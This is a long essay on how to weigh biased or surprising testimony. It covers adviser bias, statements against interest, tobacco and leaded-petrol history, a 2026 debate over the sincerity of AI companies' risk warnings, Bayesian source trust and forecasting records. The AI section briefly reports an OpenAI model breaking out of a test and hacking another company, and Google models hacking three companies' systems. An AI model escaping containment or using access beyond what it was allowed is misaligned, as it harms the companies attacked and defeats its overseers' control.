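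The listener has to decide which way an interest would bias a report before hearing it. An AI company might gain from warnings that make its product sound powerful, or from reassurance that keeps regulators away. Someone who chooses between these motives afterwards can explain away anything the company says, much as the witch-trial judges did. If both motives seem real, warnings and reassurances should both count for somewhat less. For example, if the scientist misreports a quarter of the time in each direction, a warning has a ratio of 1.3 and a reassurance a ratio of 0.7.

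### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision-maker should sometimes choose an adviser who leans the same way they do. Such an adviser can be useful because their advice is most informative when it goes against their bias. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies this idea to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser could not. For example, if a general who has supported every previous war opposes the next one, the president should probably take that as a warning.

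Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested a simple version of this on 201 people. In one treatment, a computer drew a ball from an urn with eight blue balls and two red ones, and participants could win a dollar by guessing its colour. They first had to consult one of two experts. The red expert knew the colour 70% of the time and otherwise said "red", while the blue expert knew it 30% of the time and otherwise said "blue".

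Participants chose the more reliable red expert about three-quarters of the time, but that expert's advice was useless to them. When the red expert says "red", the ball is still blue with probability 55%, so the best guess is blue whatever the expert says. The blue expert says "red" only when the ball is red, so following the blue expert raises the chance of a correct guess from 80% to 86%.

Most biases are less absolute than this. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert with a model in which advisers lean by different amounts. A minister is considering a project whose benefit could be anything between −*t* and *t*, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the benefit and also has a personal stake, *a*, which is negative if the adviser would lose from the project. The adviser recommends the project whenever the benefit plus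 *a* is above zero, so:

expected benefit after a recommendation = (*t* − *a*) / 2

expected benefit after advice against = −(*t* + *a*) / 2

If *t* is 10, two advisers with opposite stakes compare as follows:

| | Adviser who would lose 6 | Adviser who would gain 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recommending the project | 20% | 80% |
| Expected benefit after a recommendation | 8 | 2 |
| Expected benefit after advice against | −2 | −8 |

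A recommendation from the opposed adviser is a much better sign for the project, but the minister will seldom hear one. A minister who would personally gain 3 from the project would go ahead even if the opposed adviser said no, since 3 − 2 is still positive. Letterie and Swank conclude that a minister who only wants information should pick an adviser with the same stake as the minister.

Voters seem to allow for bias too. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 US presidential campaigns to compare newspaper readers' voting intentions before and after their paper endorsed a candidate. An endorsement of the Democrat influenced readers less if it came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one, and the reverse held for endorsements of the Republican. Extremely biased papers had little or no influence.

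A *statement against interest* is a report that goes against the speaker's own interests, which makes it harder to attribute to a selfish motive. American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for some such statements when the person who made them can't appear. Their reasoning is that people seldom invent things that could cost them money or send them to prison.

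Speaking against one's own interests is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. In the example of the chief scientist, removing the motive entirely raised the ratio of a warning only to 1.6, because the scientist often saw danger where there was none. Listeners may also scrutinize such a speaker too little. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) discuss evidence that some people examine a message less closely when its source takes an unexpected position, though surprise can also make people more attentive.

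### Testing for a motive

An assessor can test how much a motive explains in the following steps:

1. Name the motive and the people who have it.
2. Write down which report it predicts, before looking at what those people said.
3. Compare them with equally informed people who lack the motive.
4. Compare what they say now with what they said before the motive existed.
5. Look for statements that cost the speaker more than they were likely to bring in.

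The tobacco industry is a good case for trying out these tests, because lawsuits and leaks later made its internal papers public. Cigarette makers wanted to keep selling cigarettes, so we would expect them to reassure smokers. On 4 January 1954, most of the large American companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health".

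Researchers with no financial interest in tobacco disagreed with the industry about the risks of smoking. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in British hospital patients. The same split appeared decades later over passive smoking. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on its health effects and found that 94% of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that it was harmless, compared with 13% of the others.

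The companies' private papers were more alarming than their advertisements. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research and reported that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in July 1963 that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

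One company eventually made a public statement against its own interest. In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major American cigarette makers, admitted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. The admission was part of a settlement with states that were suing the industry, so it was less against Liggett's interest than it appeared. But Liggett would have had little reason to admit to a harm that didn't exist.

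The assessor has to weigh what a speaker risks against what the speaker stands to gain, as the history of leaded petrol shows. In October 1924 several workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after making tetraethyl lead, the additive that stopped engines from knocking. On 30 October Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had discovered its use in petrol, poured some over his hands in front of reporters and inhaled the fumes. He was risking his own health, which made the demonstration look sincere, but the future of a very profitable product depended on it. In January 1923 he had written privately that work with organic lead had affected his lungs.

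### The dispute over AI companies' warnings

In the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies publicly asked for limits on their own work. More than 1,100 employees had already asked the US government in July for ways to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, and on 12 September the four biggest companies endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block the training or release of a model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

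As in 2023, the argument turned to what the insiders stood to gain, and some people saw their warnings as salesmanship. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so the financial motive was large.

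In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes a version of this argument that doesn't require anyone to lie. AI companies are spending enormous sums on an unproven business, so they need investors to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. An AI powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also do routine work, such as answering customers' emails. Serazio concludes that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend it.

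In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) also accepts that Coxon was sincere. He worries that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and he asks what the insiders know. When CNN asked how AI could kill everyone, Coxon pointed to an already public incident in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at that number.

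Others suspected a bid for favourable rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, told the companies in September to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline them instead of a system of official approval. Sacks later called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth a trillion dollars can afford auditors and delays that might ruin a small competitor.

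In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that all these stories are clearly false. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very foolish. The first two arguments use the comparisons in steps 3 and 4 above.

### Experts without a stake

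Yoshua Bengio is Alexander's best example of someone who warns about AI without working for a company that sells it. Geoffrey Hinton is a weaker example. Alexander counts him as unaffiliated, but he worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could speak, so he belongs with the people who gave up a position. Alexander also relies on the latest AI Impacts survey, in which over half the respondents, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Even allowing for the low response rate, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the worry.

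It doesn't show that people outside the companies are "just as concerned", because that would require asking both groups the same question. Field's survey did this on a small scale, and people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. If warnings were mainly sales talk, people in industry should have been less likely to say so. However, in the later interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, staff at leading companies took explosive growth in AI more seriously than academics did. Their position may therefore partly explain how powerful they expect AI to be soon, even if it doesn't explain their fear of it.

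Yann LeCun, the third of the researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If fear sells AI, he is speaking against his own interest. Having a product to sell doesn't by itself explain his calm, because Amodei has one too and is alarmed. The theory of regulatory capture fits both men better, because strict rules would favour companies that are already ahead, like Amodei's, and hurt newer rivals, like LeCun's. But on that theory, LeCun also has an interest in being reassuring.

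### What the leaders said earlier

Amodei easily passes the test of earlier statements. Alexander quotes an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. By 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he had already expressed the main idea behind his 2026 proposals. He said in an interview that he worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could be made to cooperate.

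The record of OpenAI's leaders is more mixed. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that he did not mention this threat when he addressed Congress in 2023, and instead listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation. If Altman wanted to exaggerate the danger to get favourable rules, Congress was the obvious place to do it, so the omission fits a motive to reassure better than a motive to alarm.

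Brockman does less well on this test. Alexander cites a *New Yorker* article in which Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser, remembers proposing a coalition of AI companies to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley says Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an old meeting, and Brockman may have changed his mind since, but his recent warning deserves less credit for consistency than Amodei's.

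Early statements rule out a motive that came later, but not a selection effect. Amodei may have gone into AI partly because he already believed it would be enormously powerful and dangerous. If so, the 2013 discussion shows both that he was sincere and that he held the belief before there was much evidence from modern AI systems.

Cigarette makers reassured the public while their own staff were privately worried. If AI warnings were a sales campaign, we would expect the opposite pattern, with private conversations calmer than public ones. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. Amodei argued inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release, and Coxon describes former colleagues' fears as sincere. Court cases may eventually produce better evidence, as they did for tobacco. Emails in which executives laughed at the danger they described in public would strongly support the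 critics.

### What the warnings cost

Several people risked a lot of money by speaking out. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep them, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Coxon probably gave up millions. It would be perverse to call these warnings advertising when the speakers were prepared to lose their shares in the companies.

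The executives have risked much less by asking for a law. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observes that nobody seems willing to slow the race. Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without conditions, which would in effect be a statement against interest. They have not done so, but this is only weak evidence that they are insincere. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer, so sincere and insincere executives would both ask for a rule that binds everyone. Amodei gives roughly this reason for wanting a law.

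A better test would be whether the companies accept rules that cost them more than their rivals. Amodei's waiting period might meet this test if it applied only to the most advanced models, since it would then affect the leading companies first. Strict liability for harm, which Sacks prefers, would also be costly for them and would do less to keep small competitors out. If the companies supported audits but fought liability, the charge of regulatory capture would be more convincing.

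Proving regulatory capture would mainly discredit the proposed rules. Companies can exploit a real danger to get rules that suit them, and a sincere warning can include a request. Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs also brought up funding for research. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. This position accounts for the companies' interests without treating them as evidence that AI is safe.

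### Sincere warnings that also sell

The tests so far don't refute Serazio, who never claimed that the speakers were lying. If Amodei would have given the same warning without any commercial benefit, the benefit doesn't change the warning's likelihood ratio. But commercial interests can also influence who is funded or employed. Investors may prefer founders who believe that AI will transform the world, and a company may tolerate employees who call its product terrifyingly powerful more readily than those who call it disappointing. This selection effect would lead the public to hear more warnings, even though all of them were sincere. The remedy is to give more weight to people whose careers never depended on such investors.

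It also helps to separate the parts of a warning that flatter the company from the parts that embarrass it. Saying that its AI is powerful enough to escape might help a company's marketing. But in the OpenAI incident, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball quotes her conclusion that OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place", which a company gains little by admitting. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists further admissions in September, including OpenAI's discovery of more safety breaches and Google's announcement that its models had hacked three companies' systems. These disclosures deserve more weight than general statements about superintelligence, although they are direct evidence only of poor control over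 present systems and indirect evidence of a risk of extinction.

On the evidence so far, Alexander is right that sales and regulatory advantage don't explain where the warnings came from, though they may explain some of the timing, the publicity and the details of what the companies want from Congress. The critics' better argument is Ball's complaint about missing reasons, which the political scientist David Karpf (2026) shares in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. Karpf thinks the insiders believe what they are saying, but that this gives no one else a reason to believe it. His conclusion is fair when the insiders offer only a number, but it goes too far if they have seen unpublished results.

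People who offer reassurance need the same scrutiny. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting attacks on those who warn about AI in order to keep it unregulated. Investors in companies that expect to lose from regulation have an obvious reason to call the danger exaggerated. Neither their motive nor Anthropic's share sale affects how dangerous AI is, but a warning from one of these investors would be stronger evidence than another reassurance.

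## Distrusting a source because it disagrees

A listener who knows nothing about a speaker's interests may still distrust the speaker because of what they say. Nobody would doubt a friend who mentions meeting a neighbour walking a collie. If the friend said the animal was an elephant, most people would question the friend's reliability, but they might also think it more likely than before that an elephant was nearby. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025), the source of this example, shows that a report can make a listener trust the witness less and still make the reported event more probable.

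When a specialist calls a new technology dangerous, people often reason that it is very probably safe, so the specialist can't be very competent. That conclusion is partly right, but it doesn't justify ignoring the warning.

### How one report changes two estimates

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a model of a listener who is unsure about both a claim and its source. The source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. McGrew objects that hardly any real witness is perfect, and that imperfect witnesses rarely answer at random. A milder version of the model avoids at least the first problem.

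Suppose that a source is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a coin-flipper, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. The listener gives a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous. The source then says "dangerous". There are four possibilities:

| | Probability before the report | Chance of saying "dangerous" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source, dangerous technology | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
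| Reliable source, safe technology | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Coin-flipper, dangerous technology | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Coin-flipper, safe technology | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 34% |

To update either estimate, the listener adds up the rows that fit it and divides by the total:

P(source is reliable) = (4.5 + 4.5) / 34 = 26%

P(technology is dangerous) = (4.5 + 2.5) / 34 = 21%

The listener's trust falls from 50% to 26%, because the most likely explanation of the warning is a coin-flipper talking about a safe technology. But the probability of danger still doubles, because a reliable source would be nine times as likely to give the warning if the technology were dangerous, while a coin-flipper would be equally likely to give it either way. If the source had said "safe" instead, trust would have risen to 62% and the probability of danger would have fallen to about 5%.

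A listener can go wrong here by using the lower trust to reweigh the report that caused it. Someone who decides that the source has only a 26% chance of being reliable, and then uses that figure to work out the effect of the warning, gets a 15% chance of danger instead of 21%, because they have counted their low prior against the warning twice. The 26% is the right figure for the source's next report on a different subject. People do seem to carry their doubts forward to later reports. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which participants who had heard a source make an unexpected claim rated its next claim lower than those who had heard an expected one. The effect was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations.

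Some reports are improbable merely because they are specific, and that is no reason to distrust their source. McGrew imagines a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a witness who has a 75% chance of telling the truth. The witness says that ticket 1 won, which had a 1% chance. Trust in the witness stays at 75%, because a false report was no more likely to name ticket 1 than a true one, and the probability that ticket 1 won rises to 75%. If a second, equally good witness then says that ticket 2 won, trust in the second witness falls from 75% to 43%, because the listener already thinks ticket 1 probably won. Even so, the probability that ticket 2 won rises from about 0.25% to 43%.

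An engineer who warns that one particular valve in a reactor will jam on cold mornings is in much the same position as the first witness. That fault was unlikely to be the problem, given everything else that could go wrong with a reactor, but such a specific warning shouldn't make anyone trust the engineer less.

Independent agreement can restore lost trust. If a second source, initially considered as reliable as the first, also says "dangerous" without having heard the first, the probability of danger rises from 21% to 38%, and the probability that the first source is reliable rises from 26% to 35%. After four such warnings, the probability of danger is 77%, and each source has a 53% chance of being reliable, slightly higher than before the first warning.

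Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss a stranger effect, in which several independent witnesses to an unlikely story can deserve more confidence than witnesses to a likely one. Suppose inspectors are trying to name the part of a machine that will fail first, and each has a 50% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses. One inspector's answer has a 63% chance of being right if there are four equally suspect parts, and a 51% chance if there are a hundred. But if two inspectors separately name the same part, they have an 89% chance of being right with four parts and a 99% chance with a hundred, because two inspectors who were both guessing would hardly ever pick the same part out of a hundred.

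### When a warning should make a listener less worried

In the example with the coin-flipper, the warning's weight depends on *r*, the average chance that the source is right, taken over all the kinds of source it might be:

likelihood ratio of a warning = *r* / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%, so the ratio is about 2.3. The listener's prior for danger doesn't appear in the formula. However improbable the danger seems, the warning raises its probability as long as *r* is above 50%. If there is any chance that the source is reliable, *r* can fall to 50% only if there is also some chance that the source is worse than a coin-flipper. (The formula assumes that the source is equally accurate about safe and dangerous technologies, but a source that warns too often leads to the same conclusion.)

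Suppose the listener replaces the coin-flipper with someone who is wrong 90% of the time, such as a liar. If the source is equally likely to be the expert or the liar, *r* is 50% and the warning changes nothing. If the source is 70% likely to be the liar, *r* is 34% and the warning lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 5%. But by the symmetry argument, the same listener would then have to raise the probability to 18% if the source said "safe". Few people who dismiss a specialist's warning would be frightened by the same specialist's reassurance, so few of them can believe that the specialist is worse than chance.

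Judging a source by whether its reports sound plausible also works badly when the listener knows little about the subject. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated listeners who heard ten reports from a source of unknown quality. Some listeners adjusted their trust after each report, based on how well it fitted their existing beliefs. Others assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time. Both groups ended up almost equally accurate. Neither did well when the source was usually wrong, because listeners who began with some trust took its consistent falsehoods as a sign that it was reliable.

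*Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes 2018) notes that adjusting trust in a source can work better than keeping a fixed estimate of its reliability, if the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough. A chemist who hears someone misdescribe a familiar reaction learns something about that person's reliability. Most people have no comparable knowledge of a new technology, so when a warning contradicts their expectations, they learn little about how reliable its source is.

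### How people judge experts who disagree with them

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether people decide if a scientist is an expert by looking at the scientist's conclusion. They showed about 1,500 American adults descriptions of fictional scientists with doctorates and posts at leading universities. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed guns. For each topic, some participants read that the scientist considered the risk high, and others read that the same scientist considered it low. Participants then said whether they considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

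The answers depended heavily on participants' values. When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, egalitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than individualists to accept the scientist as an expert. When the same scientist called the evidence unsettled, individualists were the more likely group, by over 50 points. The pattern for nuclear waste was similar but weaker.

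Some gap of this kind is reasonable. If one listener starts with a 10% chance of danger and another with 90%, and both hear the source in the table say "dangerous", their trust in the source ends at 26% and 62% respectively, even though both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. But the rule can't justify the 10% or the 90%. If those figures come from evidence about nuclear waste, the difference in trust reflects that evidence. If they come from a general liking for free markets or regulation, the listeners are judging the scientists by their own politics.

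The larger problem comes when people count the experts after grading them. Suppose that 60 of 100 specialists call a technology dangerous and 40 call it safe. Using the figures above, a listener who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous might accept 26% of the first group as real experts and 62% of the second. That leaves about 16 experts who say "dangerous" and 25 who say "safe". The listener now believes that experts favour "safe" by about three to two, when they actually favour "dangerous" by the same margin. A listener who starts at 90% would overestimate the majority for "dangerous".

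In a second experiment, reported in *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) tested how people react when told what most experts think. They recruited 325 people in the United States and 400 in Australia and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Another saw a quotation from a highly qualified climate scientist, with a photograph. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants also answered five questions about their support for free markets.

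People who saw the message about consensus put agreement among climate scientists at 91% on average, compared with 57% for people who didn't see it. Overall, the message slightly increased acceptance that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, it had the most effect on supporters of free markets, who had been the most doubtful. But in the United States, strong supporters of free markets who saw the message were less accepting of human-caused warming, and less trusting of climate scientists, than similar people who hadn't seen it.

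To explain this, Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a model in which a person's support for free markets affects both their trust in climate scientists and their belief in human-caused warming. They estimated that Americans who distrusted the scientists and rejected human-caused warming would still see an 84% chance that the scientists would agree on it, perhaps because they suspected conspiracy or groupthink. The figure for similar Australians was 48%.

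Distrustful people who see an 84% chance of a false consensus have reason to treat a consensus as weak evidence, but not as evidence against global warming. It would count against warming only if they also thought scientists were less likely to agree if the warming were real than if it were not. In the American model, they put the chance of a consensus at under 5% if the warming is real, so they consider the scientists less reliable than a coin flip. This second estimate is probably unreliable, because few people distrust climate scientists and still accept what they say about the climate.

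The reversal is also uncertain. The message accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in acceptance of human-caused warming, while support for free markets accounted for 26%, and the difference between the two countries was on the edge of statistical significance. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015) found the opposite in the United States, where a shorter message moved conservatives further towards acceptance than it moved liberals. Most experiments with such messages have not found people moving away from the consensus. Kahan's finding that people are slow to recognise experts who disagree with them is therefore a safer guide to ordinary behaviour than the idea that expert warnings backfire.

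### Reasons that don't depend on the answer

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen defends a rule called *independence*, which would stop people from judging experts by their conclusions. Under this rule, when two people disagree, neither should rely on the reasoning behind their own opinion to decide how much weight the other's opinion deserves. *From Independence to Conciliationism* explains the rule's purpose by giving an argument it is meant to block: she disagrees with me, but I am right, so she is wrong and her disagreement doesn't matter.

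Under this rule, someone who thinks a reactor is safe may discount an engineer for never having worked on that type of reactor, or for having been wrong about several earlier ones, but not for calling this one dangerous. The coin-flipper arithmetic mostly follows the rule, since the warning's ratio of 2.3 came entirely from the listener's trust before hearing it. The listener who reweighed the warning with the lower trust broke the rule, because that lower figure depended on the listener's own opinion about the danger.

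Some conclusions, however, seem absurd enough to discredit anyone who holds them. Christensen describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. If one says each person owes $43 and the other says $45, neither has much reason to assume the other made the mistake. But if one says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can surely ignore that answer.

Christensen replies that the second friend can reject the $450 answer without relying on their own calculation. A share of a bill can't be larger than the bill, so anyone who says otherwise is probably joking, lying or badly confused. The second friend can also be more confident that they aren't joking than that the other person isn't. Both reasons would be just as good if the second friend had never worked out an answer.

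If an engineer warned that a reactor could release more energy than its fuel contains, a listener could dismiss the warning using physics that the reactor's supporters and critics both accept. But a listener who says "no reactor could possibly contaminate that much land" is assuming an answer to the disputed question. The claim may be true, but the listener needs separate evidence for it before using it to judge which engineers are competent.

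Independence is less helpful when two people disagree about nearly everything. If they set aside every belief they dispute, they may have nothing left to judge each other by. Philosophers also disagree about how to state the rule. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's version and proposes another that avoids them. Christensen also has doubts about conciliationism, the view that disagreement should often make people much less sure of their opinions. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he says he would be more confident in it if all excellent epistemologists accepted it.

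A rough version of the rule is enough for a listener weighing warnings. They can repeat Kahan's experiment on themselves by writing down a specialist's training, evidence and past record, then imagining that the specialist had reached the opposite conclusion. If the specialist now seems much better qualified, the listener has been judging the specialist by the conclusion. A small change in how qualified the specialist seems is acceptable, for the reasons in the first example, but it should affect how far the listener trusts the specialist on other subjects, not how much weight they give the present report.

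### Teaching people to expect disagreement

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside opinion. Members of an *epistemic bubble* don't hear outsiders, perhaps by accident, as when a reactor engineer's friends are all engineers. Members of an *echo chamber* may hear from outsiders often but have learned to distrust them. Meeting a few people who disagree can burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber, because its members have already heard that such people are ignorant or dishonest.

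When people expect opponents to produce evidence against a belief, it can be rational for them to ignore that evidence, and sometimes even to hold the belief more strongly. Cook and Lewandowsky describe a 1975 experiment in which believers and nonbelievers read an invented report that disproved the Resurrection. The nonbelievers became more sceptical, while the believers' faith grew stronger. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that some results of this kind are consistent with Bayes' rule. A believer who expects enemies of the faith to produce false evidence won't be surprised when some appears. This reasoning is only as good as the expectation, which many people get from the group whose beliefs are in question.

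Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, describes how a speaker can create these expectations in a single sentence. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, quotes Begby's formula as "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Begby argues that this can change how a reasonable listener should treat the opponents later. A listener who is right to trust the speaker can usually assume the speaker has considered a fair sample of the evidence, so when the opponents speak, the listener may think the speaker has already taken their case into account. Butzer agrees that people often use the tactic but rejects Begby's conclusion about its effect on what listeners ought to believe.

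An example with numbers suggests that Butzer is at least partly right. Suppose the members of a campaign group give a 50% chance that a reactor is dangerous, and would normally assume that the engineers are four times as likely to call a safe reactor safe as a dangerous one. The group's leader tells them, correctly, that the engineers are going to call the reactor safe. Members who are certain of this have in effect already heard the engineers' opinion, so they should cut their estimate to 20% straight away and leave it there when the announcement comes. But if they ignore the opinion when the leader predicts it, and again when it is announced because they expected it, they will stay at 50% without ever having taken it into account.

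The leader can avoid this objection by giving a reason to think that the engineers would call any reactor safe. The members can then ask for evidence of that claim. The announcement isn't such evidence, because the leader's prediction would also have come true if the engineers were honest and the reactor was safe. In an echo chamber, members treat each fulfilled prediction as a reason to trust the leader more and the outsiders less.

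Either side of a dispute about risk can encourage people to distrust a source because it disagrees. A campaigner can tell villagers that any engineer who calls the reactor safe is protecting a career, and the company can tell its staff that anyone who calls it unsafe is afraid of radiation. Yampolskiy's categories give readers a reason, in advance, to dismiss most people who might say that AI is safe. LeCun's remark that frightened people rarely build AI models gives them a reason to dismiss many of the people who say it is dangerous. Both writers may not intend this, and the reasons they give may be partly true.

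Warning people in advance that a source will disagree can also be fair. In the 1960s, a doctor who told patients that cigarette companies would deny the link between smoking and cancer was giving them useful advice. The companies had a strong incentive to deny the link whether or not it was real, and researchers without that incentive had found it. Patients could check both points without first deciding whether smoking caused cancer.

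More facts about the disputed subject are unlikely to help someone who has learned to distrust everyone outside their group, because those facts come from outsiders too. Nguyen discusses Derek Black, whose family were prominent white nationalists and who was expected to help lead the movement. At college, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, invited Black to regular Friday dinners. Black came to trust Stevenson as a person and later left the movement. Specialists can earn trust in a similar way, on matters the group isn't disputing. If an engineer tells villagers about a leak that the company wanted to hide, they have a reason to listen when the same engineer says the new reactor is safe.

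## Forecasting records of specialists, skilled forecasters and the public

A record of past predictions is another reason to trust someone, whether or not the assessor agrees with their conclusion. For a new technology, these records are short and mostly cover questions about things other than disaster, so the assessor has to decide which parts of a risk question a record is relevant to.

### What Tetlock's studies found

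Many people who follow forecasting research believe that specialists predict badly and that skilled generalists do better. Both beliefs come largely from work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Starting in the 1980s, he collected predictions from people who made a living commenting on politics and economics. On average, their predictions were little better than chance and less accurate than simple rules that extended past trends. Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, whose best volunteers did much better.

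The best-known claim about those volunteers is that they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had classified information. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that the project did so "by 25 or 30 percent". The analysts had traded in a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. The percentage refers to the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

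Tetlock added that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about the same margin. If so, analysts with secret information did roughly as well as ordinary volunteers when both groups traded in markets. That reflects badly on the analysts, but it also suggests that much of the superforecasters' lead came from how the project combined their estimates.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models, but surprisingly little good evidence that they beat domain experts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, has since acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

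In a later study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Over 25 years, specialists had a 97% chance of having given a higher probability to a case where nuclear weapons spread than to one where they didn't, compared with 89% for generalists. The specialists' lead grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

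A weapons programme takes years and needs particular materials and skills, so a specialist may know early which countries could complete one. Much the same is true of many new technologies. However, this measure tests only whether forecasters rank cases correctly. A forecaster who gave 60% to every country that later built a bomb and 59% to every other country would get a perfect score, despite greatly exaggerating the danger from most countries.

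Political forecasting records therefore don't clearly show whose forecasts about technology are more reliable. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, but that superforecasters' skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament directly compared superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of dangers from technology. It ran from June to October with 169 people, about half from each group. Many of the experts came from a community already worried about AI. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams that included both groups.

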